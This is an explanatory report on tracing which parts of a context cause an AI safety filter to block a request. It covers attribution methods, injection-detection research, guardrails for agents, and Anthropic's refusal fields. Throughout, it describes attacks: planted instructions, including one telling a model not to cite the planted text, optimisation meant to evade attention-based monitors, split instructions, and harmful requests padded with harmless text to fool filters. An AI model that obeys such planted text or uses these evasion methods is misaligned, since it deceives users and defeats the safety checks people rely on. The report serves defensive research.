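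The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a group's winnings fairly among the members. To calculate it, the reviewer adds the segments to an empty context one by one, in every possible order. The Shapley value of segment i is the average change in the score when i arrives:

Shapley(i) = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The sum covers every set S that doesn't contain i. Here |S| is the number of segments in S, and n is the number in the whole context. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the segments in S come before i. The Shapley values of all segments add up to v(N) − v(∅).

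The three measures also differ in how many runs of the filter they need. The developer's context has 22 segments, so leave-one-out takes 22 extra runs. The single-segment scores also take 22, plus one run on an empty context. Exact Shapley values need a score for each of the 4,194,304 possible subsets of segments. In practice, software estimates them from a sample of random orders.

### Three cases with the same score

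The following invented cases show how the measures can disagree. In each, the context has two segments. An empty context scores 0, the full context scores 0.9, and the filter blocks any context that scores above 0.8.

In case A, the segments are the developer's request and a file with a planted comment. The file alone scores 0.9 and the request alone scores 0. In case B, two files each contain their own weapons comment, and either file alone scores 0.9. In case C, a document names a toxic substance and the user asks how to make "the substance in the document". The request and the document each score 0.1 alone, but together they score 0.9.

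| Case | Segment | Single-segment | Leave-one-out | Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | File with the comment | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| A | Developer's request | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | First file | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B | Second file | 0.9 | 0 | 0.45 |
| C | User's request | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |
| C | Document | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.45 |

All three measures give the right answer in case A. In case B, leave-one-out gives each file 0, because the other file alone keeps the score at 0.9. A reviewer who used only leave-one-out would conclude that neither file mattered, although the two files are the entire cause. In case C, the single-segment scores are so low that both segments look harmless.

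Shapley values avoid both mistakes but are the same in cases B and C. In case B, whichever file arrives first adds 0.9 and the other adds nothing, so each gets (0.9 + 0) / 2 = 0.45. In case C, whichever segment arrives first adds 0.1 and the other adds 0.8, so each gets (0.1 + 0.8) / 2 = 0.45. Someone who saw only these values couldn't tell that a stranger's file was enough to cause the block in case B, while the block in case C depended on the user's own words.

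The reviewer therefore needs the subset scores too. The most useful summary is a list of the smallest sets of segments that cause a block by themselves. In case A, the only such set is the file. In case B, each file is its own set, and in case C, the set is the request and the document together. For the developer's 22 segments, 46 runs would cover the full context, the empty one, each segment alone and each segment removed, and another 231 would cover every pair. These runs would miss a trigger that needs three or more segments, but the reviewer could often suspect one from the leave-one-out scores, because removing any necessary segment lowers the score.

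A segment can also lower the score. If the file with the comment scored 0.95 alone and 0.85 together with the developer's request, her request would have a leave-one-out score of −0.1. A list of triggers alone wouldn't show this effect.

### ContextCite

With long contexts, even leave-one-out gets expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to use fewer runs. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, predict the effect of removals from a small random sample. Their method explains an answer that a model has already given:

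1. The software splits the context into parts, normally sentences.
2. It creates random versions of the context, each of which keeps about half of the sentences.
3. For each version, it measures the probability p that the model would still produce the original answer, and converts it to log(p / (1 − p)).
4. It fits a formula that predicts this number by adding up one weight for each sentence present. The weights are the attribution scores.

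The fitting method pushes most weights to zero, which works because a statement usually depends on only a few sentences. In one example, 32 random versions were enough for a context of 98 sentences. When Cohen-Wang and colleagues planted an instruction in the context, it got the highest score more than 95% of the time.

To explain a block, a reviewer could use the filter's score in place of the answer's probability. The conversion in step 3 fits the linear probe in Anthropic's system because it turns the probe's score back into z, the value from which the probe calculated the score.

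A sum of weights can't represent segments that substitute for each other or work only in combination, though. Fitted directly to the four scores in each case, the formula gives each file in case B and each segment in case C a weight of 0.45, so the weights, like the Shapley values, don't distinguish the two cases. But for the full context, the formula predicts 1.125 in case B, which is impossible, and 0.725 in case C, which is too low for a block. A reviewer should therefore compare the predictions with real scores before relying on the weights.

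### TracLLM

*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) studies both patterns. It calls an output an "existence game" if any one of several texts is enough to produce it, and a "unanimity game" if all of them are necessary. Cases B and C fit these definitions if the filter's verdict is treated as just "block" or "no block".

TracLLM saves time by searching groups of texts before it looks at single ones. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it would work like this:

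1. It halves the context repeatedly until there are more than five groups, in this case eight groups of 25 texts.
2. It gives each group a score, treating the group as if it were one text.
3. It keeps the five groups with the highest scores and discards the others.
4. It splits each remaining group in half and scores the halves.
5. It repeats the last two steps until each of the five groups contains a single text.

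TracLLM calculates leave-one-out, single-text and Shapley scores for each text and uses the highest of the three. It also changes the Shapley calculation to average only the largest 20% of the changes a group causes. In case C, this would favour the orders in which the document comes after the request and adds 0.8 over those in which it comes first and adds 0.1.

Wang, Zou and colleagues prove that the search, with exact Shapley values, always finds the responsible texts in an existence or unanimity game, as long as it looks for at least as many texts as are responsible. Real outputs may not fit either pattern exactly, and the software only estimates the Shapley values. The experiments still support the approach for combinations like case C. When two planted texts produced a false answer only together, TracLLM found 91% to 95% of them, while scoring each text alone found 14% to 36%.

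Asking the model which texts it used would be simpler, but a planted text can include an instruction that makes the model less likely to cite it. Wang, Zou and colleagues asked GPT-4o to cite its sources for false answers on the Natural Questions dataset, and it identified 88% of the planted documents. When they added an instruction such as "Do not cite this passage" to each planted document, it identified 50%.

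### AttnTrace

Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *AttnTrace*, use the model's attention, as Sightline does. They found two problems with simply averaging the attention from the answer to every token of a source. First, most of the attention on a text goes to a few tokens, often full stops, so the rest add noise. Second, if several texts push the model towards the same answer, the attention spreads out among them and each looks less important.

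AttnTrace deals with both problems:

1. It picks a random 40% of the texts in the context and adds the model's original answer after them.
2. It runs the model on this shorter context and records the attention from the answer to each earlier token, averaged over the whole model.
3. For each text, it averages only the five tokens that received the most attention.
4. It repeats this with 30 random selections and combines the scores. The texts with the highest totals are the suspects.

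A smaller selection is less likely to contain several planted texts, so they compete less for attention.

Wang, Geng and colleagues compared the methods on false answers to 100 questions from HotpotQA. For each question, an attacker had planted five documents supporting the same false answer, and the system retrieved 50 texts. Each method then named five suspects. Precision (the share of suspects that were planted) equals recall (the share of planted documents that the method found) for every method, because the number of suspects matches the number of planted documents.

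| Method | Precision and recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Single-text | 0.77 | 2.1 |
| Shapley, estimated | 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.74 | 170.2 |
| TracLLM | 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.95 | 8.1 |

AttnTrace was the most accurate and took around 10 seconds, compared with over 100 for TracLLM. Leave-one-out did badly for the same reason as in case B, since any one of the planted documents could produce the false answer. Single-text scores came close to TracLLM's accuracy in a fraction of the time, so they are a sensible first step, although they fail when texts work only in combination. ContextCite's time is somewhat inflated because the test used 500 random versions per answer, far more than it normally needs.

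An attacker who knows about AttnTrace might try to write text that controls a model's answer while receiving little of the model's attention. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested this by using a program to optimise extra words at the start or end of a planted text for both goals. They also made evasion easier by letting AttnTrace use only one layer of the model, so the attacker had less to suppress. The planted text still produced the attacker's answer at least 94% of the time, and whenever it did, AttnTrace ranked it first.

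This result is encouraging, but it comes from testing one optimisation program against one model with 8 billion parameters. Splitting an instruction into four pieces scattered around the context worked somewhat better for the attacker. When AttnTrace listed five suspects, it found between 77% and 87% of the pieces, depending on the dataset. When it listed ten, it found at least 88%, but more than half of the suspects were not part of the attack.

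The method can also find a short passage in a long document. Wang, Geng and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a research paper of about 18,000 words that contained a hidden instruction to write a positive review. AttnTrace used a small open model to examine the paper in 100-word passages, and in 36 seconds it ranked the passage containing the instruction first. The method could also help locate a comment in a large source file, once an initial test has shown which file to examine.

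### From answers to verdicts

All these results concern text that a model wrote. The tests most similar to a block involve jamming, an attack that makes the model decline to answer. With three planted documents and five suspects per question, both TracLLM and AttnTrace found every planted document, and removing the suspects stopped the attack completely. This is good evidence that a reviewer could trace some model refusals, but a separate filter may react to different features of the text.

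Methods based on removal are fairly easy to adapt, because a filter's score can replace the probability of an answer. AttnTrace is harder to adapt because it measures attention from the words of the answer, and there is no answer if an input check stops the developer's request. Llama Guard writes its verdict as a word, so a reviewer could measure attention from that word, but a linear probe only outputs a number. Wang, Geng and colleagues didn't test either kind of filter.

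The cause is harder to identify when the filter checks the assistant's output. Suppose the assistant quotes the weapons comment from the file and the filter cuts it off mid-sentence. If the reviewer removes the file but keeps the unfinished answer, the quotation may still score above the threshold, and the assistant's own words will look like the only cause. If the reviewer removes the file and has the assistant answer again, the quotation disappears and the file looks like the cause. Both results are correct, and a report on the block should include both, because the first alone leaves out the stranger's part.

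Attribution can also help a filter before it reaches a verdict. DataSentinel, a detector for planted instructions, flagged every harmless long context in one of the AttnTrace tests. When it checked only the three texts that had most influenced the model's answer, its false positive rate fell to 6%, but it then missed up to 21% of the attacks, depending on their type. This approach needs an answer to trace, so it can't help with a block that comes before the model has written anything.

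*A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety* (Islam and Surdeanu, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on filter verdicts. Islam and Surdeanu trained a small filter to label a prompt as safe or unsafe and to mark the words that justify the label. They compared its marked words with those chosen by two general methods, one based on Shapley values and one that, like ContextCite, fits a simple formula to random removals. On one dataset, the overlap with the reference words was 79.6% for their filter, 45.9% for the Shapley method and 31.7% for the removal-based method.

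The comparison favours the new filter because it learned from reference words produced in the same way as those in the test. A language model chose them as words that make a prompt look safe or unsafe, but a filter's verdict may depend on other words, and a method that correctly identified those would score low. Islam and Surdeanu's other test gives better evidence of what causes a verdict. When they hid the three words that the filter had marked most confidently, its F1 score for detecting unsafe prompts fell from 87.8% to 37.8%. The marked words clearly affected the verdict, but they came from single prompts, so the test didn't involve working out whether a user's sentence or a third party's file was responsible.

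Explanations of false positives can be especially useful. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) applied Shapley values to a classifier for toxic comments and found that the method sometimes highlighted single swear words or political terms in harmless comments the classifier had flagged. The paper counts this as a weakness of the explanations. But if the classifier did react to one harmless word, the explanation correctly identifies the classifier's mistake, which a reviewer of the block needs to know about.

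A correct attribution still doesn't show that anyone did something wrong. *CausalArmor* (2026) describes a defence that uses leave-one-out scores to check whether an agent's action depends more on the user's request or on untrusted text. Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Is Not Authority*, tested this kind of signal on 24 sets of matched cases. In one example, a user asks an agent to send money to Alice, and her account number comes either from the user or from a legitimate banking tool. The payment is the same either way. In all 24 sets, moving the necessary detail from the user to the tool made the action look more like an attack. On average, the score moved further than it did when the agent took an action the user hadn't authorised. A high score for a file likewise shows only that the file influenced the result.

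### Can a filter name its own evidence?

Some filters briefly explain their verdicts, and a reliable explanation would save the reviewer all these extra runs. In *TRACE*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether such explanations point to the right text. Their benchmark contains 1,993 prompts in English and Chinese, along with answers from four models and the reasoning those models wrote before answering. Three other models labelled each text as safe or unsafe and quoted the words that justified the label. The researchers used the majority label and kept a quotation only if it supported that label and appeared word for word in the text. If no quotation qualified, people reviewed the case.

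Wu and colleagues tested 18 filters, but only three of the model families give explanations. The next table shows the results for YuFeng-XGuard-8B, which gave the best explanations.

| Text the filter judged | F1 score of the verdicts | Overlap with the reference evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | 88.3% | 11.7% |
| Reasoning | 84.3% | 14.9% |
| Final answers | 86.1% | 13.7% |

The filter was usually right about whether a text was unsafe, but its explanations shared few words with the evidence, and some were plainly wrong. In one example, a filter called Octopus correctly labelled a prompt, the reasoning and the answer as unsafe, but its explanations did not identify the unsafe passages.

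The overlap figures probably make the explanations look worse than they are, because of how the measure works:

overlap = 2 × shared words ÷ (words in the explanation + words in the evidence)

If the evidence is ten words long and a filter quotes all of it in a 60-word explanation, the overlap is 2 × 10 ÷ 70, or 29%. An explanation that correctly paraphrases the evidence scores even lower. Even allowing for this, the scores are too low to treat a written explanation as proof of what triggered a block.

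Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish between a source that supports a statement and one that caused the model to make it. The TRACE benchmark measures support, so even a perfect score wouldn't prove that the quoted text caused a block. A filter might stop the developer's request because of a long encoded string in the package, then write an explanation that quotes the weapons comment. The quotation would match the reference evidence, but only rerunning the filter without the comment could reveal that the block remains.

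### What can go wrong in a rerun

The biggest obstacle is the developer's limited access to the filter. She normally sees a notice and perhaps a category, but no score, and she can't run the filter separately from the assistant. She could delete files one at a time and retry, but she would learn only whether each version was blocked. In case B, she would see the same notice after removing either file. Retrying might also lead to stricter filtering, since a series of slightly altered requests can look like an attempt to get around the filter.

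Investigators can sometimes trace an output using a different model from the one that produced it. Wang, Geng and colleagues used a small open model to trace false answers from GPT-5 and found 92% of the planted instructions. Using a different filter to explain a block is riskier, because results can differ even between two products built on the same model. In Cohen's malware test, Gemini's API blocked a file that the Gemini chatbot analysed. A reliable investigation needs the provider's own filter with the settings it had at the time of the block, whether or not the provider shows the user the results.

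Those settings may no longer exist. After Anthropic retrained its biology classifier in August 2026, for example, a reviewer who reran a July request would be testing a different filter. The provider needs to keep the old version, its threshold and the exact text of the context, including pages that may have changed since. The reviewer should first check that the full context still gets the original score. If it doesn't, the removals show how the current filter responds, which may not be how the filter responded to the developer's request.

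Some filters are also partly random. A filter that writes out its reasoning may word it differently each time. *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?* (2026) found that repeating the reasoning almost never changed the verdict. The score could still move slightly, and near the threshold a small change is enough to cause or lift a block. The reviewer can run the full context several times to see how much the score varies. If it varies by 0.03, a leave-one-out score of 0.02 is no evidence that a segment mattered.

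Long contexts take longer to trace because there are more parts to remove and each run is slower. On stories averaging about 18,000 words, leave-one-out took 464 seconds per answer and AttnTrace took 44. A more thorough Shapley estimate on the same stories took about 76 minutes, compared with 11 for TracLLM. These times would be acceptable for a disputed block that a person reviews, but not for every block at a large provider.

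*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (Liaw, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) shows that leave-one-out can require much less computation. The method treats each token as if it had a dial running from fully present to fully absent. The model's gradients, which measure how the result responds to a slight turn of each dial, help predict the effect of removing a token entirely. For a given margin of error, the number of model runs needed doesn't grow with the length of the context, and halving the margin roughly doubles the number of runs. Liaw and colleagues also prove that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better.

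Their guarantee holds only if complicated interactions among tokens have small effects, and their experiments used a model with just 1 billion parameters. The method also needs access to the model's internal computations, so it would suit a provider but not an outside reviewer. In case B, it would only produce the misleading score of 0 with less computation.

Finally, removing text can create a context that the filter would never normally receive. If the reviewer deletes loader.py, the developer's request to check the package remains, along with a tool call that seems to have returned nothing. This gap may affect the filter's score. A neutral placeholder, like the one in NeuroTaint's removal test, avoids the gap, but it is also new text that can affect the score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text and call this a design choice.

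Testing a segment on its own can be similarly misleading. If the reviewer puts the weapons comment into an empty context as a user message, it looks like a user's request for a weapon. The same words may get a lower score inside a tool result, labelled as part of a source file. The reviewer should keep each segment's original role and labels, and try both deleting the segment and replacing it with neutral text. If the block disappears either way, the segment very likely helped cause it. If deleting loader.py removes the block but replacing it doesn't, the reviewer should test other replacements before naming the file as the trigger.

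## Does origin reveal the user's intent, and what should a filter do with it?

Origin is weak evidence of intent. If a stranger wrote the text that caused a block, the user is more likely to be innocent, but some users choose a dangerous document on purpose or hide their own request in a file that looks like someone else's. A filter can still use origin to decide whom to hold responsible and how to help the user continue. A response's safety depends mainly on what it would give the reader, whoever wrote the text that prompted it.

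### The same paragraph in four cases

Suppose the same paragraph about making a weapon causes a block in each of these cases.

| Case | What the log contains | What the user wants |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen file | A tool call in which the assistant opened a stranger's file | A security review |
| Chosen document | An upload of a stranger's document | An explanation or translation |
| Hidden request | A tool call or an upload | Help with the weapon |
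| Unread paste | A user message containing the paragraph | Help with something else in the pasted text |

The unseen file and the hidden request can produce identical logs, since both may show only a security check of a public package. The unread paste looks much worse in a log because the paragraph is in the user's own message, but the hypothetical developer may have copied 400 lines of program output to ask about an error at the end. A rule that excuses third-party text and blames users for their own messages would clear the person who hid a request and blame the developer.

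The user's task is better evidence of intent than the origin of the text. An assistant can check a package for security problems without answering a question about weapons in one of its comments. If the user's next message is "now answer the question in that comment", the security check starts to look like a pretext. If a developer pastes output that includes a paragraph about a weapon, but asks only about an error and never returns to the weapon, she probably didn't care about the paragraph or hadn't noticed it. A careful misuser could imitate this behaviour, but wouldn't get the information about the weapon that way.

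The file's publisher and publication date are weaker evidence of the user's intent. If a package appeared an hour ago and has no other users, the user might have published it to disguise their own request. But new malware also comes in new packages, and the developer would have good reason to ask for a check.

### When the user chose the document

A user who chooses a document knows roughly what it is about and can't claim otherwise, but users may choose the same document for different purposes. A journalist might want a summary of an extremist pamphlet, while a recruiter for the movement might want it translated.

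In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) paired each of 1,357 harmful texts with nine ordinary tasks and gave every pair to nine models. A moderation classifier then labelled the responses. On average, the models gave a harmful response for 51% of the texts when translating, 40% when summarising and 35% when explaining, but only 7% when writing new posts on the same topic.

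Chu and colleagues treat these responses as failures, citing a professional code that requires human translators to refuse material that could harm the public. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) instead counts it as an error when a model refuses to translate a question about making a toxic gas at home.

The two papers disagree less than they seem to, because a translated question contains no instructions. Chu and colleagues used answers to harmful questions, written by a model without safety training. Translating such an answer can give instructions to people who couldn't read the original. A short summary gives much less to someone who has already read the document.

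The classifier's labels don't capture this difference, since a faithful translation of a harmful text is likely to count as harmful even if the model added nothing. Chu and colleagues also scored how closely each harmful response followed the supplied text, on a scale from 1 to 5. Translations averaged 4.94. GPT-5.2's harmful responses averaged 4.14 when it was asked to extend the text, so it was adding more of its own material. A request to fill in a document's missing steps therefore deserves more suspicion than a request to summarise the same document.

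Company policy also affects what counts as a failure. According to the blogger thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, OpenAI's 2025 rules let its models transform hazardous information that the user supplies, but not sexual content involving minors. This may partly explain why GPT-5.2 gave harmful responses in 36% of Chu and colleagues' tests, compared with 22% for the older GPT-4 Turbo.

### Why not exempt third-party text?

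If third-party text causes unfair blocks, the simplest remedy is to stop filtering it. The main objection is that people who want forbidden help would then put their requests in documents.

Exempting text in files from a filter could quickly change what origin reveals about intent. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a filter blocks 1,000 requests because of weapons text, 900 from innocent users and 100 from people who want the weapon. The text is in a file in 800 of the innocent requests and 10 of the others. Only about 1% of the file requests are then misuse, so an exemption looks reasonable. But once the provider announces it, misusers have a reason to put the text in files. If 90 of the 100 now use files, misuse rises to about 10% of the file requests, and the filter stops none of it.

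A filter should apply the same standard to a response wherever the request came from, because instructions for making a weapon are equally dangerous whether the question was in the user's message or a code comment. Origin can help settle whether the block counts against the user's account and whether she can continue without the file that contained the request. A misuser who hides a request in a document may avoid blame, but still doesn't get the instructions.

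OpenAI has moved towards judging responses in this way, for a different reason. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) found that models trained to refuse relied too much on how a request was worded. OpenAI's o3 model fully answered a technical question about setting off pyrotechnics from a distance, but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

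Their new training method scores each response for helpfulness and safety, both from 0 to 1, and multiplies the scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety

A complete but dangerous answer earns 0 because its safety score is 0, while a safe overview with a helpfulness score of 0.6 earns 0.6. OpenAI also changed its policy on illegal activity, and the test is now whether a response would make harmful action materially easier.

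Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model that differed only in this part of their safety training. People who compared answers to 2,000 real prompts rated 90% of the new version's answers safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the new version more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained version more helpful in 30%. In a separate automated evaluation, the new version did slightly worse on openly malicious requests for help with illegal activity. The method trains the answering model, and the prompts weren't designed to test planted documents, so the results support the reply to the objection only indirectly.

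The reply also needs an exception for threats. Under OpenAI's policy, a model should refuse to give even general information if the user clearly states an intention to cause harm. If a stranger writes "I want to blow up this building" in a comment, the developer hasn't stated that intention, and treating the comment as hers would deny her an answer the policy allows. Someone could exploit this by hiding a real threat in a file, but would gain only the general information the policy already permits for other users.

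### StepGuard

A filter can report where a danger came from separately from whether the assistant handled it safely. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *StepGuard*, built a small model that does this for agents. Before each tool call, it reads the user's request, the steps so far and the proposed action, then returns:

- a verdict of safe or unsafe on the action
- whether the context contains a source of risk
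- the type of source, from a list that includes malicious users, instructions planted in outside content, corrupted tool results and the agent's own mistakes

It can also check a finished run and identify the first unsafe step.

Microsoft also separates attacks by users from attacks in documents, but StepGuard can identify an attack and still label the agent's action safe. In one example, a user asks an agent to publish a trading signal for Tesla shares and adds a fake system note telling it to announce a fraud investigation instead. The agent publishes only the verified signal. StepGuard labels the action "safe" and lists a malicious user instruction as the source of risk.

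In another example, a user asks an agent to read a post on Twitter. The post contains an instruction to block several shopping sites on the company network, and the agent tries to follow it. StepGuard labels the action "unsafe" and identifies planted instructions as the source. Unlike in the Tesla example, where a malicious request leads to a harmless action, the user's request here is innocent and the action is dangerous.

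Zheng and colleagues generated the training data in groups to teach this distinction. Each group started with a run in which the agent takes one unsafe action. They kept everything before that action and generated two safe endings, one in which the agent refuses and one in which it identifies the danger and finishes the job another way. They also added a run that uses the same tools for a harmless job. Because the unsafe run and its two safe versions share the same beginning, the guard can't classify them correctly just by detecting suspicious text.

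StepGuard was trained on 7,000 examples. After the first stage of training, it was overcautious, with 91% accuracy on unsafe cases and 69% on safe ones. In the second stage, a correct verdict earned half a point, and a correct source earned another half only if the verdict was also right. This stage also gave more weight to whichever group had the lower accuracy. Afterward, accuracy was 86% on unsafe cases and 78% on safe ones.

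The table shows what happened when Zheng and colleagues added StepGuard to a working agent. AgentDojo and AgentDyn test attacks through planted instructions. AgentHarm tests harmful requests from users, and its harm score measures how far the agent carried them out.

| Test | Attack success or harm score, without and with StepGuard | Harmless tasks completed, without and with StepGuard |
|---|---|---|
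| AgentDojo | 25.1%, 1.2% | 89.7%, 90.7% |
| AgentDyn | 21.2%, 9.3% | 73.3%, 66.7% |
| AgentHarm | 22.8, 3.4 | 70.9%, 52.8% |

Protection against planted instructions slightly reduced the number of harmless tasks the agent completed on AgentDojo, and reduced it somewhat more on AgentDyn. Protection against malicious users caused a much larger drop of 18 percentage points. An action prompted by a planted instruction often has nothing to do with the user's request, so the guard can compare the two. When the user is malicious, the action matches the request, so the guard has to judge the request itself.

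StepGuard still sometimes fails to separate the two questions. Zheng and colleagues examined 307 safe cases that it had labeled unsafe. In 79 of them, the context was suspicious but the agent had handled it safely. The developer's assistant would be in the same position if it read the weapons comment, ignored it and finished the review.

The published accuracy figures measure the verdict, not how often the source label is right. The label may also be less accurate for malicious users. Of the 10,815 generated records from which the training examples came, 63% involved instructions planted in outside content and 2% involved malicious users or attempts to get around safety training. Before using such labels to decide whether to penalise someone, a provider would need to test them for that purpose.

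### Can a filter ignore the documents?

A provider could also give the filter the whole context and tell it to judge only the user's request. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well filters do this when the documents are harmless. It tested three versions of Llama Guard and two of OpenAI's open models, GPT-oss-20B and GPT-oss-120B, which were instructed to act as filters.

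Each filter classified 6,795 harmful questions twice, once alone and once with five passages from Wikipedia. The passages didn't make the questions less harmful, so the verdicts should have stayed the same. On average, the verdict changed for 10.9% of the questions, and 72% of those changes replaced a correct verdict with a wrong one. The share of harmful questions that the filters missed rose by about seven percentage points. Llama Guard 4 changed its verdict most often, in 24% of cases.

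The filters also classified answers to these questions from eight models, including the two GPT-oss models themselves. Adding the passages to the question changed 8.4% of the classifications, even though the answers were the same. She et al. checked 150 of these changes by hand and found that 64% were for the worse.

For harmless questions that sound dangerous, by contrast, about 14% of the input verdicts changed, and only a third of those changes were mistakes. The Wikipedia passages seem to have pushed the filters towards "safe", which prevented some false positives but also let more harmful questions through. The ordinary files in the developer's package could therefore affect whether the weapons comment causes a block. People who want to misuse a model also have a reason to surround their requests with harmless text.

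Adding one passage changed many verdicts, and adding more made little further difference for most filters. Randomly chosen passages also changed verdicts, so the effect wasn't limited to material about the question.

She and colleagues then rewrote the filters' instructions to say that the input might contain retrieved documents, which the filter should ignore. This reduced changed verdicts for all five filters when they checked answers, but for only three when they checked questions. The reductions were limited. For four of the five filters checking questions, a larger share of the remaining changes were mistakes. Having GPT-oss-120B reason for longer reduced changes by about 0.5 percentage points for questions and 1.5 for answers.

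A provider that wanted to exempt documents therefore couldn't rely on an instruction to ignore them. Software that sent the filter only the user's message would exempt them reliably, but the filter would then miss every request hidden in a file.

### What to do with a suspicious segment

A provider has several alternatives to stopping the whole request, but each has drawbacks for both security and the user.

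| Response | Security cost | Cost to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Screen each segment separately | Misses requests spread over several segments | More chances of a false positive |
| Remove the suspect segment and retry | Lets malware avoid inspection | An incomplete answer |
| Judge only the output | Some harmful text may get out before the check stops it | Answers that stop partway |
| Use a fallback model | The other model may still give harmful help | Usually a weaker answer |
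| Ask a person to review | Reviewers make mistakes and can be overwhelmed | Delay and loss of privacy |

Screening segments separately can catch text that a filter overlooks in a long input. Chu and colleagues tested this with requests to translate 94 hateful passages. When Llama Guard 3 checked each passage and its request alone, GPT-5.2 produced no harmful translations. When the filter checked the passage as part of a longer, mostly harmless input, GPT-5.2 gave a harmful response in 76% of cases. Checking the same input in pieces of up to 300 words cut that to 3%. With OpenAI's own moderation filter, the rate was 5% when it checked whole inputs and 1% when it checked them in pieces.

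Every input in that experiment contained a hateful passage, so the results don't show how many harmless requests the extra checks would block. If a filter wrongly flags a share f of harmless segments, and its mistakes are independent, the chance of at least one false positive among n segments is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With f at 0.1% and the 22 segments in the developer's context, the chance is about 2.2%. Checking segments separately would also miss a trigger that exists only when segments are combined. A provider could check both the segments and the whole context, but this would require more computation and produce more false positives.

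A flagged segment needn't stop the whole task. *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025) describes a research assistant that checks the address and content of each source it finds. A source that fails either check gets the lowest possible score, so the assistant can continue with the others. This approach suits web pages the user never saw, because excluding one usually removes nothing she asked for.

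Removing a file from a security review is more dangerous. A filter that silently removed the file containing the Hades worm would do what the attackers apparently wanted. The assistant should at least tell the developer that nobody has checked loader.py. It could also remove only the comment and analyse the remaining code, which would take away the attackers' protection, but this works only if the filter can locate the trigger precisely. In Li and colleagues' tests of TabooRAG, filters sometimes removed harmless passages and kept the planted one. Removal doesn't help when the user chose the document, because she wants to discuss it.

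Judging only the output works well for the unseen file and the unread paste. The assistant can read the weapons paragraph, and the filter blocks nothing unless the answer contains something dangerous. This approach also stops a hidden request without anyone having to prove what the user intended. But a filter that checks only the answer can miss coded language, which is why Cunningham and colleagues' exchange classifier checks the question as well. Quoting the comment to warn the developer could also cause a block, so the assistant should describe it instead, for example as "text about weapons". For agents, the check has to cover tool calls, because an agent can send an email or change a network setting before it writes any answer. StepGuard took about 0.6 seconds per call, or 7% of the total time for an AgentDojo task.

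Falling back to a weaker model lets the user continue without settling who was responsible. The weaker model is probably good enough to answer a question about the package's licence, but in a security review it might miss a vulnerability that the original model would have found, so the developer needs to know which model did the work. Passing on the request is fairly safe if the weaker model lacks the capability to help with a weapon. However, that model may be easier to manipulate with planted instructions, so the provider shouldn't give it the same access to tools without checking this first.

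Human review makes most sense when the right response depends on the user's purpose, as with the journalist and the recruiter. A reviewer can ask why the user needs a translation and look at the work it is for. But a review takes minutes or days, which is too slow for an agent opening hundreds of files, and it exposes the user's documents to a stranger. Attackers could also overwhelm reviewers by planting triggers in many places.

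Who reviews the case also matters. The research assistant with the source checks lets the user override its guard when the guard's confidence falls below a set level. This helps an honest user who knows a source is harmless, but someone who had hidden a request in a file could approve it himself. For weapons content, someone other than the requester would have to decide.

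## What are blocked users told today, and what can they contest?

When Anthropic blocks a request and another model answers it, the user sees a notice of the switch. Software built on Claude usually also receives the policy area the block falls under, such as biology. Neither message identifies the text that caused the block or where that text came from. A user can complain about a single block, but the formal appeals Anthropic describes are for action against accounts.

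### The refusal message

Suppose the hypothetical developer's assistant runs on Claude Fable 5.1 through Anthropic's API, and an input check stops her security review because of the weapons comment. The assistant's software receives a response with an ID, the model's name, an empty answer, token counts and the stop code "refusal". Anthropic's guide to refusals describes two more fields about the reason for the block, a category and an explanation. The explanation is a sentence such as "This request was declined because it could enable cyber harm." Anthropic advises programmers to display this sentence but not to write software that depends on its wording, which can change.

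The category is normally one of five.

| Category | What it covers | Harmless work that may set it off | Charge if the block comes before any output |
|---|---|---|---|
| cyber | Malware, exploits and other cyber harm | Ordinary security work | No |
| bio | Dangerous lab methods and other biological harm | Life sciences research | Yes |
| frontier_llm | Help with developing competing AI models | Ordinary machine learning | Yes |
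| reasoning_extraction | Requests to reproduce the model's internal reasoning | Prompts with a "reasoning" section to fill in | Yes |
| general_harms | Other areas of the usage policy | Various | No |

Both fields can also be null, meaning empty, if the block doesn't match a named category. Anthropic calls null a normal and permanent value, so the developer can't expect a reason to appear later. She would know only that a classifier had stopped her request.

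Even a complete block message has no field for the text that triggered the block or where that text came from, though the category can be a clue. If a user asks for a security review of a package and the category is "bio", her own question is an unlikely trigger, and she might search the files for text about biology. The category "cyber" would help much less, because it would fit her question, the package's code and any planted text about hacking.

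For one category, the guide does suggest where to look. A "reasoning_extraction" refusal usually comes from a prompt that asks the model to write out its thinking, and Anthropic warns that this request may be in the system instructions or a tool description. The user normally writes neither, so Anthropic is officially advising programmers to look beyond her message, but she depends on the programmer to do it.

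The guide covers Fable 5 and 5.1, Opus 5 and 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, but not Fable 5.2, which Anthropic launched on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes Fable 5.2 as having strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, so the model's refusals probably work in much the same way.

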